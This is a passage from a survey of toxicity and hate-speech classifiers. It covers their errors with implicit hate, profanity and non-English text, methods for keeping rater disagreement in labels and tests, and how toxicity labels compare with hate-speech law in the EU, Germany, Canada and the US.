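Failures to detect implicit hate are harder to fix than errors about identity terms, because recognising implicit hate takes background knowledge. Lees and colleagues trained their model further on examples of covert toxicity, such as subtle slights against a minority. It still reached an AUC of only 0.607, meaning it ranked a covertly toxic text above a harmless one about 61% of the time. Perspective classified 85% of HateCheck's implicit insults correctly, but those sentences, unlike "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve", name a group and pair it with something plainly degrading.

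Swearing causes the opposite error. Unitary warns that Detoxify is likely to label any comment containing profanity as toxic, even if the author is joking or being self-deprecating. Some raters would agree with that label, as the conflicting instructions for TRuST showed, but it is a mistake when the goal is to measure hate.

Ye and colleagues tested how much classifiers depend on swear words by masking them in some HateCheck sentences and adding them to others. They tested Perspective and several open language models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. When the profanity in harmless sentences was masked, accuracy on those sentences rose to nearly 100% in many cases, so the swear words had been causing false alarms. Adding a word such as "Fuck" to the end of a harmless sentence that contained no swearing led many of the models to classify it as hateful, and larger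 models tended to be affected more.

All the classifiers also detected less of the hateful text once its profanity was masked, with Perspective affected most. This result is harder to interpret because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, masking can change the correct label. For example, "You are just a ⟨slur⟩ to me" is no longer clearly hateful when the slur is hidden.

Asking models to reason before answering reduced these false alarms in larger ones but often increased them in smaller ones. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specifically for moderation, was the least affected overall by added or masked swear words. Specialised training therefore seems to have helped more than size did.

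### Words and languages missing from the training data

*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective gave a score of 0.97 to an English sentence that began with an obscene insult and continued "let it go!" Replacing the insult with its Hindi equivalent in Latin letters lowered the score to 0.10. Perspective also gave a high score to a harmless sentence. "You are a Tamilian!", which refers to an Indian ethnic group, scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17.

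To find such errors without a ready-made list of words, the team collected 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico. They looked for words unusually common in the tweets that Perspective scored as toxic in one country, then inserted each word into 33 template sentences to see how it changed the score. People from each country rated how offensive the words were. In India, a group of words that included "muslim" and "hindu" raised the score substantially, but raters found them no more offensive than words that barely affected it. Local insults such as "presstitute", an attack on journalists, had too little effect on the score.

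The insult test used English sentences containing a single Hindi word, so it shows how Perspective handled mixed-language text, which many people write online, but not how it handled Hindi as a whole. The version by Lees and colleagues, which began serving ten additional languages in December 2021, had an AUC of 0.90 on comments that mixed languages. The earlier Perspective had an AUC of 0.72, although it did not support all the languages in the test. The new model was trained on many languages at once, while its predecessors handled them separately.

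The new model's performance still varied by language, with an AUC of 0.98 in English and 0.97 in Hindi written in Latin letters, but 0.82 in Indonesian. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. OpenAI's 2022 classifier had even less training data in languages other than English, only about 5% of its texts.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) helps find these differences by adapting the tests to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, so each language needs some tests of its own.

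### How language models compare

General-purpose language models can classify texts from a short instruction, without training on toxicity labels. Atil and colleagues report that, on the 982 human-labelled texts in TRuST, GPT-4o was right 75% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 77% and o4-mini 78%, compared with 50% for Perspective and 79% for the team's own small model. The precision and recall of o4-mini imply that it wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless texts, compared with just under a quarter for the small model. Asking GPT-4o and Claude to reason step by step made both slightly less accurate.

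In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, a much larger comparison, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) of the University of Pennsylvania scored about 1.3 million artificial sentences with seven commercial systems. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, sometimes followed by a call for action against the group. Because the same phrases appeared with every group, they could see how changing the group affected the score.

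The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for the moderation endpoint of the French company Mistral. These averages exaggerate the practical disagreement, because the systems use their scales differently. OpenAI's endpoint appears to flag text that scores above about 0.40, while Mistral's does so above about 0.63. Comparing two targets within each system is more informative:

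| System | Hateful sentences about Christians | The same sentences about "woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Perspective | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Fasching and Lelkes describe such differences as inconsistent protection. Some of them may instead follow from the definition of hate speech, which usually covers religion but not political attitudes. OpenAI's endpoint distinguishes sharply between the two targets, as that definition requires, but Mistral's hardly does. For Perspective, they used the general toxicity score, which is not meant to depend on whether the target is a protected group.

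The systems also differed in how they scored the harmless sentences. Most gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's endpoint averaged about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint gave positive statements about members of the Ku Klux Klan more than 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes treat the high scores as false positives, although many content policies would prohibit praise for a racist organisation. When positive sentences contained a slur against Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.0, depending on the slur, while those from OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. Neither set of scores is clearly wrong, because there is no agreed rule for scoring such sentences.

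Nobody rated the sentences, so the study measures how much the systems differ, not which of them is right. The sentences are also simpler than most real hate speech. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the two researchers are now comparing the systems with human judgements and with American legal definitions of unprotected speech.

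Developers have since replaced most of the language models in these comparisons, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the newest ones. More recent work still finds problems with implicit hate. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) found that models with more safety training classified 69.0% of texts correctly, compared with 64.1% for models with very little. All the models had serious trouble with irony, and their accuracy differed considerably between target groups.

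The models were also overconfident, so if a language model gives 90% confidence that a text is hateful, that figure needs checking against human labels, just as a Perspective score does. A detailed written policy may settle which rule the model should apply, but its stated confidence would still need checking.

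## Keeping disagreement in the labels and in the test

A classifier can match every majority label and still contradict many of the individual ratings. Suppose ten raters read each of 100 comments. On 10 of the comments, eight raters say "toxic", and on the other 90, only one does. A classifier that flags exactly those 10 comments has 100% precision and recall against the majority labels, which are the usual test. Against the individual ratings, its precision is 80%, because two in ten raters disagree with each flag. Its recall is 47%, because 90 of the 170 "toxic" ratings went to comments it didn't flag.

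Some of those 90 ratings may be careless mistakes, and counting them all would penalize the classifier for the raters' errors. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) devised a way to remove such mistakes while keeping the differences of opinion.

### Scoring against each rater's stable opinion

The method compares the classifier with each rater's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same comment repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers. Few datasets have enough repeat ratings to show the primary label directly, so the method estimates how often ratings differ from it.

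Civil Comments includes about 100,000 repeat ratings, in which someone judged a comment they had already rated. Gordon and colleagues grouped the comments by how divided the raters were. For comments that 55–60% of raters called toxic, 29.1% of the repeat answers did not match. Two answers from one person differ when exactly one of them departs from that person's primary label. If f is the chance of a departure, the mismatch rate is r = 2f(1 − f), which gives:

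f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

With r = 0.291, f is 0.176. The next step uses f to correct the split on each comment. Random reversals pull any split towards 50–50, so the split in stable opinions must be more lopsided than the one in the ratings. If six of ten raters called a comment toxic, the estimated share whose stable opinion is "toxic" is:

(0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) ≈ 0.65

If the minority is smaller than f, the formula gives it a negative share. The method then sets that share to zero and treats the raters as unanimous. Finally, it draws about ten labels for each comment from the corrected split and calculates the usual metrics against them.

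Gordon and colleagues applied this test to an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label, and to a real one built with a popular design from Jigsaw's Kaggle competition:

| Classifier | Compared with | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor of the majority | Majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perfect predictor of the majority | Stable opinions | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
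| Real classifier | Majority labels | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Real classifier | Stable opinions | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

About half of all stable "toxic" opinions were about comments that the majority did not consider toxic, so even the perfect predictor missed them. The same correction barely affected a test of word meanings, in which a perfect predictor of the majority was still 99.7% accurate. Better engineering therefore cannot remove this problem from toxicity classifiers. However, 0.73 is the AUC of a classifier that answers only yes or no, and one that accurately ranked comments by the share of people who object could score higher.

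The size of the drop is also uncertain. Without correction for slips, the perfect predictor's AUC was 0.70. A second way of estimating the slips, which needs no repeat ratings, gave 0.81. When Gordon and colleagues checked their method on comments that some people had rated at least three times, it closed only about 35% of the gap between the AUC from single ratings and the AUC from people's most frequent answers. If that held for the whole dataset, the true figure would be nearer 0.80 than 0.73, which is still far below 1.

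The perfect predictor's result depends only on the ratings, so a project can calculate it before training anything. Gordon and colleagues suggest a small pilot, since 1,000 comments may be enough. A low result is a reason to revise the instructions, or to plan for comments that users will disagree about whatever the classifier does.

### Training on the split or on each rater

Training can preserve disagreement too. The simplest way is to train on the share of raters who chose each answer, often called a soft label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this suits classifiers because they already output a probability for each answer. Wulczyn and colleagues found that training on shares improved predictions of both the share and the majority, which supports the argument.

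A model that predicts the majority label well may still predict the split among raters poorly. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, cite a 2023 competition to detect sexist tweets, in which six people rated each tweet. The team that ranked first against majority labels came 14th to 16th when the organisers scored the entries against the distribution of ratings.

A soft label records how many raters objected but not which ones. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept track of individual raters by giving the classifier a separate output for each. All the outputs share one language model, which processes the text, but each learns only from the texts its rater labelled. One of their datasets contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by about three of 18 raters. For a new post, the classifier predicts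 the label each of the 18 would give and takes the majority.

This method predicted majority labels as well as or better than standard training on seven tasks, one on hate speech and six on emotions. The spread of its predictions also tracked raters' actual disagreement better than conventional measures of uncertainty did. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that majority labels can be inconsistent when different people rate different texts. One panel may call a phrase hateful while another accepts it, and a classifier trained on the majority labels has to learn from both judgements. A single rater's answers are more likely to be consistent.

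Giving each rater a separate model output becomes impractical when thousands of raters each label a few texts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and models each group instead of each person. It reports better results than either majority labels or models of individual raters, with less computation.

### Choosing a jury

Predicting each rater's judgement separately lets the person running a classifier choose whose judgement counts. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), that person fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by specifying traits such as gender, race or political affiliation. The program finds raters in the dataset with those traits and predicts how each would rate a new comment. Much like a film recommendation service, it bases each prediction on the text and on what it has learned from the rater's groups and own past ratings.

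The program averages the twelve predicted ratings, repeats this with 100 randomly drawn juries that fit the same specification, and takes the median result as the verdict.

For example, suppose gay raters would give "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve" an average of 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and straight raters would give it 0.6. The jury calls a comment toxic if its average is above 1, the value for "slightly toxic". With two gay jurors and ten straight ones, the average is:

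(2 × 2.4 + 10 × 0.6) / 12 = 0.90

The comment is therefore not toxic. Giving one more seat to a gay juror raises the average to 1.05 and changes the verdict to toxic. The last column below shows how often randomly drawn juries would say "toxic" if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1 around their group's average.

| Gay jurors | Straight jurors | Average | Verdict | Juries that say "toxic" |
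|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.75 | Not toxic | 19% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.90 | Not toxic | 36% |
| 3 | 9 | 1.05 | Toxic | 57% |
| 6 | 6 | 1.50 | Toxic | 96% |

The program can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Here, changing one seat is enough, which suggests that the verdict depends as much on who is on the jury as on the comment.

Gordon and colleagues trained the system on Kumar and colleagues' ratings. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for every rater. A version that was given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which the full system reduced to 0.65.

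The team then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White members found among the dataset's raters, who were 74% White. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, and they tended to do so on comments that raters had disagreed about more.

That percentage probably overstates the effect of choosing a jury, because the comparison also changed the prediction method. The new method predicted a panel's average rating more accurately even when the panel stayed the same. Running the same system with a jury that matched the original raters would show how many reversals came from the moderators' choices.

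### Tests that gave less encouraging results

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compares three ways of training BERT, a small language model from 2018, on HateXplain. One version learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaged these outputs.

| Result | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
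|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when all raters agreed | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy when they disagreed | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Accuracy when they split between "hate speech" and "offensive" | 60% | 61% | 55% |
| Average confidence when wrong about such a split | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Neither alternative recovered the accuracy lost at the border between hate speech and offence. The one-point gain from soft labels is not statistically significant, and separate outputs lowered accuracy further. When raters disagreed about a post with the majority label "offensive", the version with separate outputs was right 25% of the time, compared with 45% for the version trained on majority labels.

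The result is weaker evidence against these methods than it looks, because matching the majority of three raters is a poor test when the three disagree. Suppose two thirds of all potential raters would call a post offensive and one third would call it hate speech. When a panel of three splits over the post, the majority chooses "offensive" two times out of three. A classifier that predicted the proportions among all potential raters exactly would match the majority of these panels only 67% of the time, not much more than the 60% in the table. Averaging the separate outputs also merges the views they were meant to keep apart, as the paper acknowledges. The result does not test jury learning, because HateXplain has no information about its raters' backgrounds.

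The clearest improvement was that the classifier with separate outputs, though still wrong about border cases, was wrong with lower confidence. The paper suggests using low confidence to send contested posts to a human reviewer. This would work only if confidence were lower for contested posts than for others, and averaging 106 sets of predictions could lower it for all posts.

Bazaid and Zubiaga's results raise the same doubt. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label the comments for sexism. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters' answers on contested comments but made them worse on unanimous ones, so the overall score barely changed. Neither soft labels nor separate outputs reliably identified the contested comments.

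In their study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the small models trained on the labels had fairly similar overall scores but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles, while the small models missed implicit sexism. A moderator choosing between them on the overall score alone would not know which error to expect.

Models of individual raters may also be least accurate for the dissenters they are meant to represent. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found that predictions were less accurate for raters who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared range of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, a typical error of 1 point would grow to about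 1.2. The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference, so collecting more from each dissenter might not help.

The finding is a correlation, and careless raters could account for some of it, because people who click at random both disagree with others and are hard to predict. Lowmanstone and colleagues did not separate these raters from people with unusual but consistent views. They also left out methods that use demographic information, such as jury learning.

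### Matching a language model's confidence to the split

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained two small language models to state a confidence that reflects disagreement among people. For each text, the model gives a label, a short explanation and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. A label of "not offensive" with a confidence of 0.76 in effect predicts that 24% of raters would call the text offensive. If two of five raters (40%) did so, the prediction is off by 0.16.

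Training has two phases. The model first imitates example answers, with more weight on the label when raters agreed and more on the explanation when they disagreed. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for a sound explanation and for confidence close to the actual split among raters.

One of the datasets contains 9,649 posts that five people each rated for offensiveness. The table shows the results for Qwen 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training:

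| Training | Accuracy | Average error in the predicted split | Correlation with the real split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 67% | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Majority labels only | 82% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Labels, explanations and confidence, by imitation | 80% | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Full method | 84% | 0.16 | 0.75 |

The full method improved the predicted split without reducing accuracy. Imitation alone accounted for just over 60% of the reduction in error compared with training on majority labels. Some of the remaining error comes from the small panels. If 60% of people would object to a post, the share among five random raters differs from 0.6 by 0.17 on average, so even a model that predicted the true figure would appear wrong.

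The skill transferred only partly to new tasks. A version trained to detect sarcasm predicted the splits on offensiveness with an average error of 0.23, lower than the untrained model's 0.27 but still well above 0.16. Even when the stated confidence is accurate, it only estimates how many people would object, without identifying which people they are.

### A deployed system still has to decide

Gordon and colleagues objected to soft labels in 2021 because a news site must either publish a comment or reject it, however divided its readers are. A classifier that correctly predicts a 60–40 split has made no error, but at least 40% of people will still disagree with what the site does. If the classifier outputs only the split, someone else has to decide whether to publish the comment.

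*Jury Learning* argues that every method of deciding favours someone's view, so the people responsible should choose openly whose view to favour. Majority vote, for example, gives the most influence to whichever group supplied the most raters. Lowering the threshold lets a smaller minority block a comment, but it treats all minorities alike. A jury can give particular weight to the people a comment attacks, and its members can change with the subject, such as by adding women when the comment is about women.

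An explicit choice can still be unfair, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that outsiders can dispute it, much as lawyers in American courts can object to the exclusion of a juror. But to dispute a composition, people need some idea of what a fair one would be, and Xu and Jurgens found that most research in this area reports differences between groups without defining a fair outcome.

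The word "jury" can also make the procedure seem more legitimate than it is. Real jurors hear the case and discuss it, while these jurors are predictions of how people who never saw the comment would label it. If the predictions for a group are wrong, the published verdict misrepresents its members' opinions. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could blame unpopular decisions on its jury. They argue that the organisation that deploys the classifier remains accountable for the decisions.

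## Comparing toxicity labels with the law

A simulated jury predicts what certain people would think of a comment, whereas a court decides whether a particular person committed an offence by publishing it. The offence closest to what toxicity datasets record is incitement to hatred, which every EU member state must punish and Canada also punishes. A conviction requires every element of the offence, so a comment that all raters find toxic is still lawful if one is missing.

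### What a court asks that a rater does not

Incitement laws protect only certain groups. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, labelled 1,000 German posts according to EU rules. One post that insulted left-wing people and demanded that someone shoot them all doesn't count as incitement under those rules, because political opinion is not a protected characteristic. "Still too few synagogues on fire" does count, although it contains no rude words.

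The speaker must also have acted against the group in a specific way, such as by inciting hatred. Zufall and colleagues take their definitions from German case law, in which inciting hatred means creating or intensifying a hostile attitude that goes beyond rejection or contempt. The words must be capable of having this effect, and the speaker must intend it. Someone who writes "I can't stand Catholics" has probably not incited hatred under this definition. Toxicity raters who see a single comment have little evidence of intent, whereas a court can examine the defendant's other posts and hear their explanation.

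Words that are lawful in private can be criminal in public. *Antisemitische Volksverhetzung*, a study of German prosecutions by Hoven and Witting, reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice considers an attack public enough if it is likely to become known to a wider audience. Even a remark to one person can qualify if the speaker had to expect that person to publicise it.

Jigsaw defines toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make a reader leave a discussion, while the German offence concerns an effect on society. The research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, says the offence is meant to prevent a climate of opinion that excludes certain people so aggressively that they risk physical violence. Prosecutors have to show that the statement was suited to cause a disturbance, but not that one occurred.

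Finally, a court has to weigh the restriction against freedom of expression. *1 BvR 479/20*, a decision of Germany's constitutional court (the Bundesverfassungsgericht), concerned a former leader of the far-right party Die Rechte. He had published an online call to boycott Jewish organisations, in which he described the head of a Jewish community as an impudent "Jewish functionary". The court let his conviction stand after considering what that term means in light of German history and whether he had gone beyond peaceful debate. Toxicity raters can call a comment toxic without deciding whether its author should be free to publish it.

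### The law in Europe, Canada and the United States

The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires all member states, at a minimum, to criminalise intentional, public incitement to violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, or against a member of such a group. They must also criminalise publicly condoning, denying or grossly trivialising genocide and certain other international crimes in a way likely to incite violence or hatred against such a group. The maximum sentence must be at least one to three years in prison.

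Member states can protect more groups than this, but they can also choose to punish only conduct that is likely to disturb public order, or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. The same post can therefore be criminal in one member state and lawful in another, even if both have followed the Framework Decision correctly.

Germany's version, § 130 of its Criminal Code, goes beyond the minimum by protecting "sections of the population", which can include refugees living in Germany. It was narrower in one respect because it mentioned only groups. BUG's *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code* explains that Germany had to reword it to cover attacks on individual members.

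The table compares the main tests. The entries for Canada follow *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023), which turned Canadian laws into instructions for language models.

| Law | Protected groups | Conduct | Required effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Framework Decision, Article 1(1)(a) | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin | Publicly inciting violence or hatred | None, unless a member state adds one |
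| Germany, § 130(1) | National, racial, religious and ethnic groups; other sections of the population | Inciting hatred, calling for violent or arbitrary measures, or attacking human dignity through insults or defamation | Suited to disturb the public peace |
| Canada, section 318 | Race, colour, religion, origin, age, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or expression, disability | Advocating genocide | None |
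| Canada, section 319, public incitement | The same | Publicly inciting hatred | Likely to lead to a breach of the peace |
| United States, First Amendment | No list | No general offence of hate speech | Imminent lawbreaking, for calls to violence |

Section 319 also contains an offence of wilfully promoting hatred outside private conversation. Defences include making a true statement and pointing out hateful material in good faith to get it removed. Perspective often made errors on similar texts, such as replies that quoted hate to condemn it. Separate human rights codes in some Canadian provinces and territories cover statements likely to expose people to "hatred or contempt". Luo and colleagues note that breaking these codes usually leads to compensation for the victim, not prison.

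The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in Brandenburg v. Ohio, a state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Zufall and colleagues concluded that US law could not serve as the basis for a hate speech detector because it has no general ban on hate speech. The amendment restricts only the government, so private companies can set stricter rules for their own services.

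The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 adds duties for online services but no new speech offences. It defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. Services that host users' content must accept reports of illegal material, decide on them promptly and objectively, and give reasons when they remove something. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risk that their services spread illegal content. Users can challenge decisions before independent dispute-settlement bodies. The Act does not require platforms to monitor all user posts, nor does it mention toxicity scores. A platform that removed every comment scoring above 0.8 for toxicity would still have to assess reports about lower-scoring comments.

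### One post under § 130(1)

One post in the dataset by Zufall and colleagues calls "German potatoes" a degenerate, subhuman race that deserves "to be wiped out and replaced". "Potato" is derogatory slang for an ethnic German. Most raters would probably call the post toxic, as it combines an insult with a call for extermination. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, uses it to show how § 130(1) no. 1 works. That provision can be written as a logical formula, in which ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

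offence = (incites hatred ∨ calls for violent or arbitrary measures) ∧ (protected group ∨ section of the population ∨ individual member) ∧ suited to disturb the public peace

1. **Conduct.** The post calls for violent measures, so this element is present whether or not it also incites hatred.
2. **Target.** Germans are a national group, and § 130 protects majorities as well as minorities. They also count as a section of the population, because they make up only about 90% of the country's residents.
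3. **Public peace.** Von Cossel considers this element absent. As the majority, Germans do not face the systemic vulnerability or realistic threat of exclusion that he says it requires.

The post has only two of the three elements, so it is not an offence under this provision. A toxicity scheme has no equivalent step. The scheme of Zufall and colleagues would still classify the post as punishable, because it targets a national group and incites violence. They followed the EU minimum and left out the optional condition about public order.

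The conclusion depends on the public-peace requirement, which is the least certain element. Hoven and Witting note that courts cannot test empirically whether a statement could disturb the peace, so they have wide discretion. Another court might decide that a call to exterminate any group is enough. The post might also be an offence under § 130(2), which covers distributing such content or making it available to the public, whether or not it could disturb the peace. The penalty is up to three years in prison or a fine. Von Cossel's example therefore shows that a charge fails if one element is missing, but it does not show that the post is lawful in Germany.

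Prosecutors have closed real cases for similar reasons. In one case described by Hoven and Witting, a comment under a photograph of a refugee boat, apparently off Italy, said someone should shoot the passengers. The prosecutors found no offence because the passengers were not part of Germany's population. A rater who considered only the words would have no reason to ask where the passengers lived.

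### How much toxic text is illegal

Zufall and colleagues turned the EU rule into a series of yes-or-no questions that people without legal training could answer. Raters first decided whether a post mentioned a group or a member of one, and whether race, religion, nationality or a similar characteristic defined that group. They then decided whether the post incited hatred or violence. A post counted as punishable if it targeted a protected group and incited either one. Raters gave posters the benefit of the doubt when irony made the meaning unclear.

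The 1,000 posts included 425 tweets that an earlier project had labelled abusive or insulting. Only about four of these (0.9%) were punishable. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.4%, but even at the top of that range, at least 97 in 100 abusive tweets were not incitement.

That percentage doesn't show how many of the tweets were lawful, because the questions covered only incitement and not other offences, such as Holocaust denial and threats. *Hate speech im Internet* (Janssen and Hefendehl, 2024) explains that "hate speech" is not itself an offence in Germany, but a post can fall under § 130 or under § 185, which punishes insults. "You are an idiot" could be a criminal insult in some circumstances, though never incitement to hatred. The EU list of groups also excludes refugees and foreigners in general, who were the most common targets in the dataset.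 Some posts about them might be punishable under the broader German list.

Another part of the dataset shows how much the choice of offence can matter. The team found 80 hateful posts that had featured in court decisions, but only about five (6.2%) were punishable under its scheme. Some of the others may have led to acquittals, or to convictions for different offences or for attacks on groups outside the EU list. Without the verdicts, a reader can't tell how often the scheme and the courts disagreed.

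Luo and colleagues compared legal definitions with the labels from Civil Comments. They randomly selected 418 comments with a toxicity value above 0.5, meaning that more than half the raters had marked them as toxic. Law students checked the comments against eleven definitions: two sections of the Canadian Criminal Code, four human rights codes, and the hateful conduct policies of Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Meta and TikTok. At least three students judged each comment, and the majority decided.

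Ten of the 418 comments, or 2.4%, broke at least one of the definitions. A moderator who used the toxicity label to find violations would therefore have wrongly flagged the other 97.6%. The students marked another 17 comments as unclear, and if all of those were violations, the share would rise to 6.5%. The share that broke criminal law could be lower than 2.4%, because breaking a platform's policy was enough to count. Luo and colleagues describe the conduct covered by the Criminal Code as more severe than that covered by the other nine definitions.

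Luo and colleagues also checked small samples from datasets about hate. Of 20 posts from a dataset of implicit hate, nine were originally labelled hateful, but the students found no violations. In one of these posts, the writer asked how anyone could lend money to a person "who can be deported at will". Luo and colleagues consider this discriminatory but not hate speech in the legal sense, because it doesn't directly insult, dehumanise or humiliate anyone. In 20 posts from HateXplain, however, the students found ten violations, while eight posts were originally labelled hateful. Texts from that dataset, some of which came from the social network Gab, may be more extreme.

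Experts rarely agree that a post is illegal, even among posts already labelled as hate. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, gave three experts 100 English tweets that crowd workers had labelled hateful towards immigrants or women. The experts judged whether each tweet was prosecutable under Greek, Italian and UK law. The table shows how many experts considered each tweet prosecutable.

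| Law | All three | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Italian | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 |
| UK | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 |

The share of tweets counted as illegal depends heavily on how many of the three experts must agree. Under Greek law, it is 4% if all three must agree, 20% if a majority is enough, and 52% if one is enough. Toxicity labels usually follow the majority vote, but criminal courts resolve reasonable doubt in the defendant's favour, which is an argument for requiring all three experts to agree. The sample is too small to rank the three countries, although some differences follow from the laws themselves. Most of the tweets fell outside the Italian law because it doesn't cover gender, and more of the tweets about immigrants were prosecutable under UK law than under Greek or Italian law.

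DeTox is a much larger dataset, published by Demus and colleagues in 2022. According to von Cossel, it contains 10,278 German tweets labelled for toxicity and for specific criminal offences, including § 130, with about nine toxicity labels for every illegality label. If every illegal tweet were also toxic, about 11% of the toxic tweets would be illegal. That is far above the 0.9% in the study by Zufall and colleagues, partly because DeTox covers several offences. The ratio alone is not enough to work out how many illegal tweets had no toxicity label.

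These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. They also depend on how the researchers chose the texts and which laws they applied. But in all four datasets, most texts that raters found toxic, abusive or hateful did not clearly break the law.

### How much legal experts disagree

Legal labels also depend on who gives them. The table lists the agreement in each study as kappa, except that Luo and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha.

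| Judges and method | Texts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| German prosecutors, using their training | 156 invented posts | 0.79 |
| Laypeople, using a version of the yes-or-no questions | The same posts | 0.48 |
| Laypeople, using the text of § 130 | The same posts | 0.31 |
| Two laypeople, using the EU questions | Full dataset of 1,000 posts | 0.33 |
| One lawyer compared with each layperson | 101 of those posts | 0.43 and 0.37 |
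| Canadian law students | First set of 488 posts | 0.62 |
| Three experts, Greek law | 100 hateful tweets | 0.19 on average |
| Three experts, Italian law | The same tweets | 0.42 on average |
| Three experts, UK law | The same tweets | 0.43 on average |

*Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) gives the figures for the invented posts. Zufall and colleagues had volunteers write these because prosecutors who see a punishable published post must open an investigation. The prosecutors came from one of Germany's specialised cybercrime centres, so they were applying a familiar law in their own language. The volunteers were also trying to write incitement, which may have made the legal questions clearer than usual.

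The experts in Korre and colleagues' study had a harder task. One was a doctoral candidate in criminal law, another was a master's student in criminology, and the third had a master's degree in European law. They worked with English translations of laws from three countries, and each spent about ten hours on the 100 tweets, including time working out hashtags and slang. The gap between 0.79 and 0.19 therefore reflects differences in expertise, familiarity with the law and choice of texts, and doesn't show that Greek law is four times as ambiguous as German law.

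One of the tweets they disagreed about was "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts thought the call for deportation was not necessarily racially motivated. The third considered the date, the political climate and the reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border, and concluded that the tweet was prosecutable. The experts differed on how much background to consider, which better knowledge of the statute would not resolve. The instructions for a legal dataset, like those for a toxicity dataset, need to specify this.

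When the decision is broken into smaller questions, raters disagree most about whether a post incites hatred. In the full German dataset, agreement on this question ranged from 0.00 to 0.39, compared with 0.52 to 0.70 on whether the post targeted any relevant group and 0.56 to 0.74 on whether it incited violence. Raters can usually recognise a call to burn or shoot people, but they find it much harder to say when contempt becomes incitement to hatred, which is the distinction that matters most for offensive text without an explicit threat.

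The percentage of matching answers alone would make the two laypeople's agreement look stronger than it was. Von Cossel reports that they gave the same final answer on 868 of the 1,000 posts, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.33.

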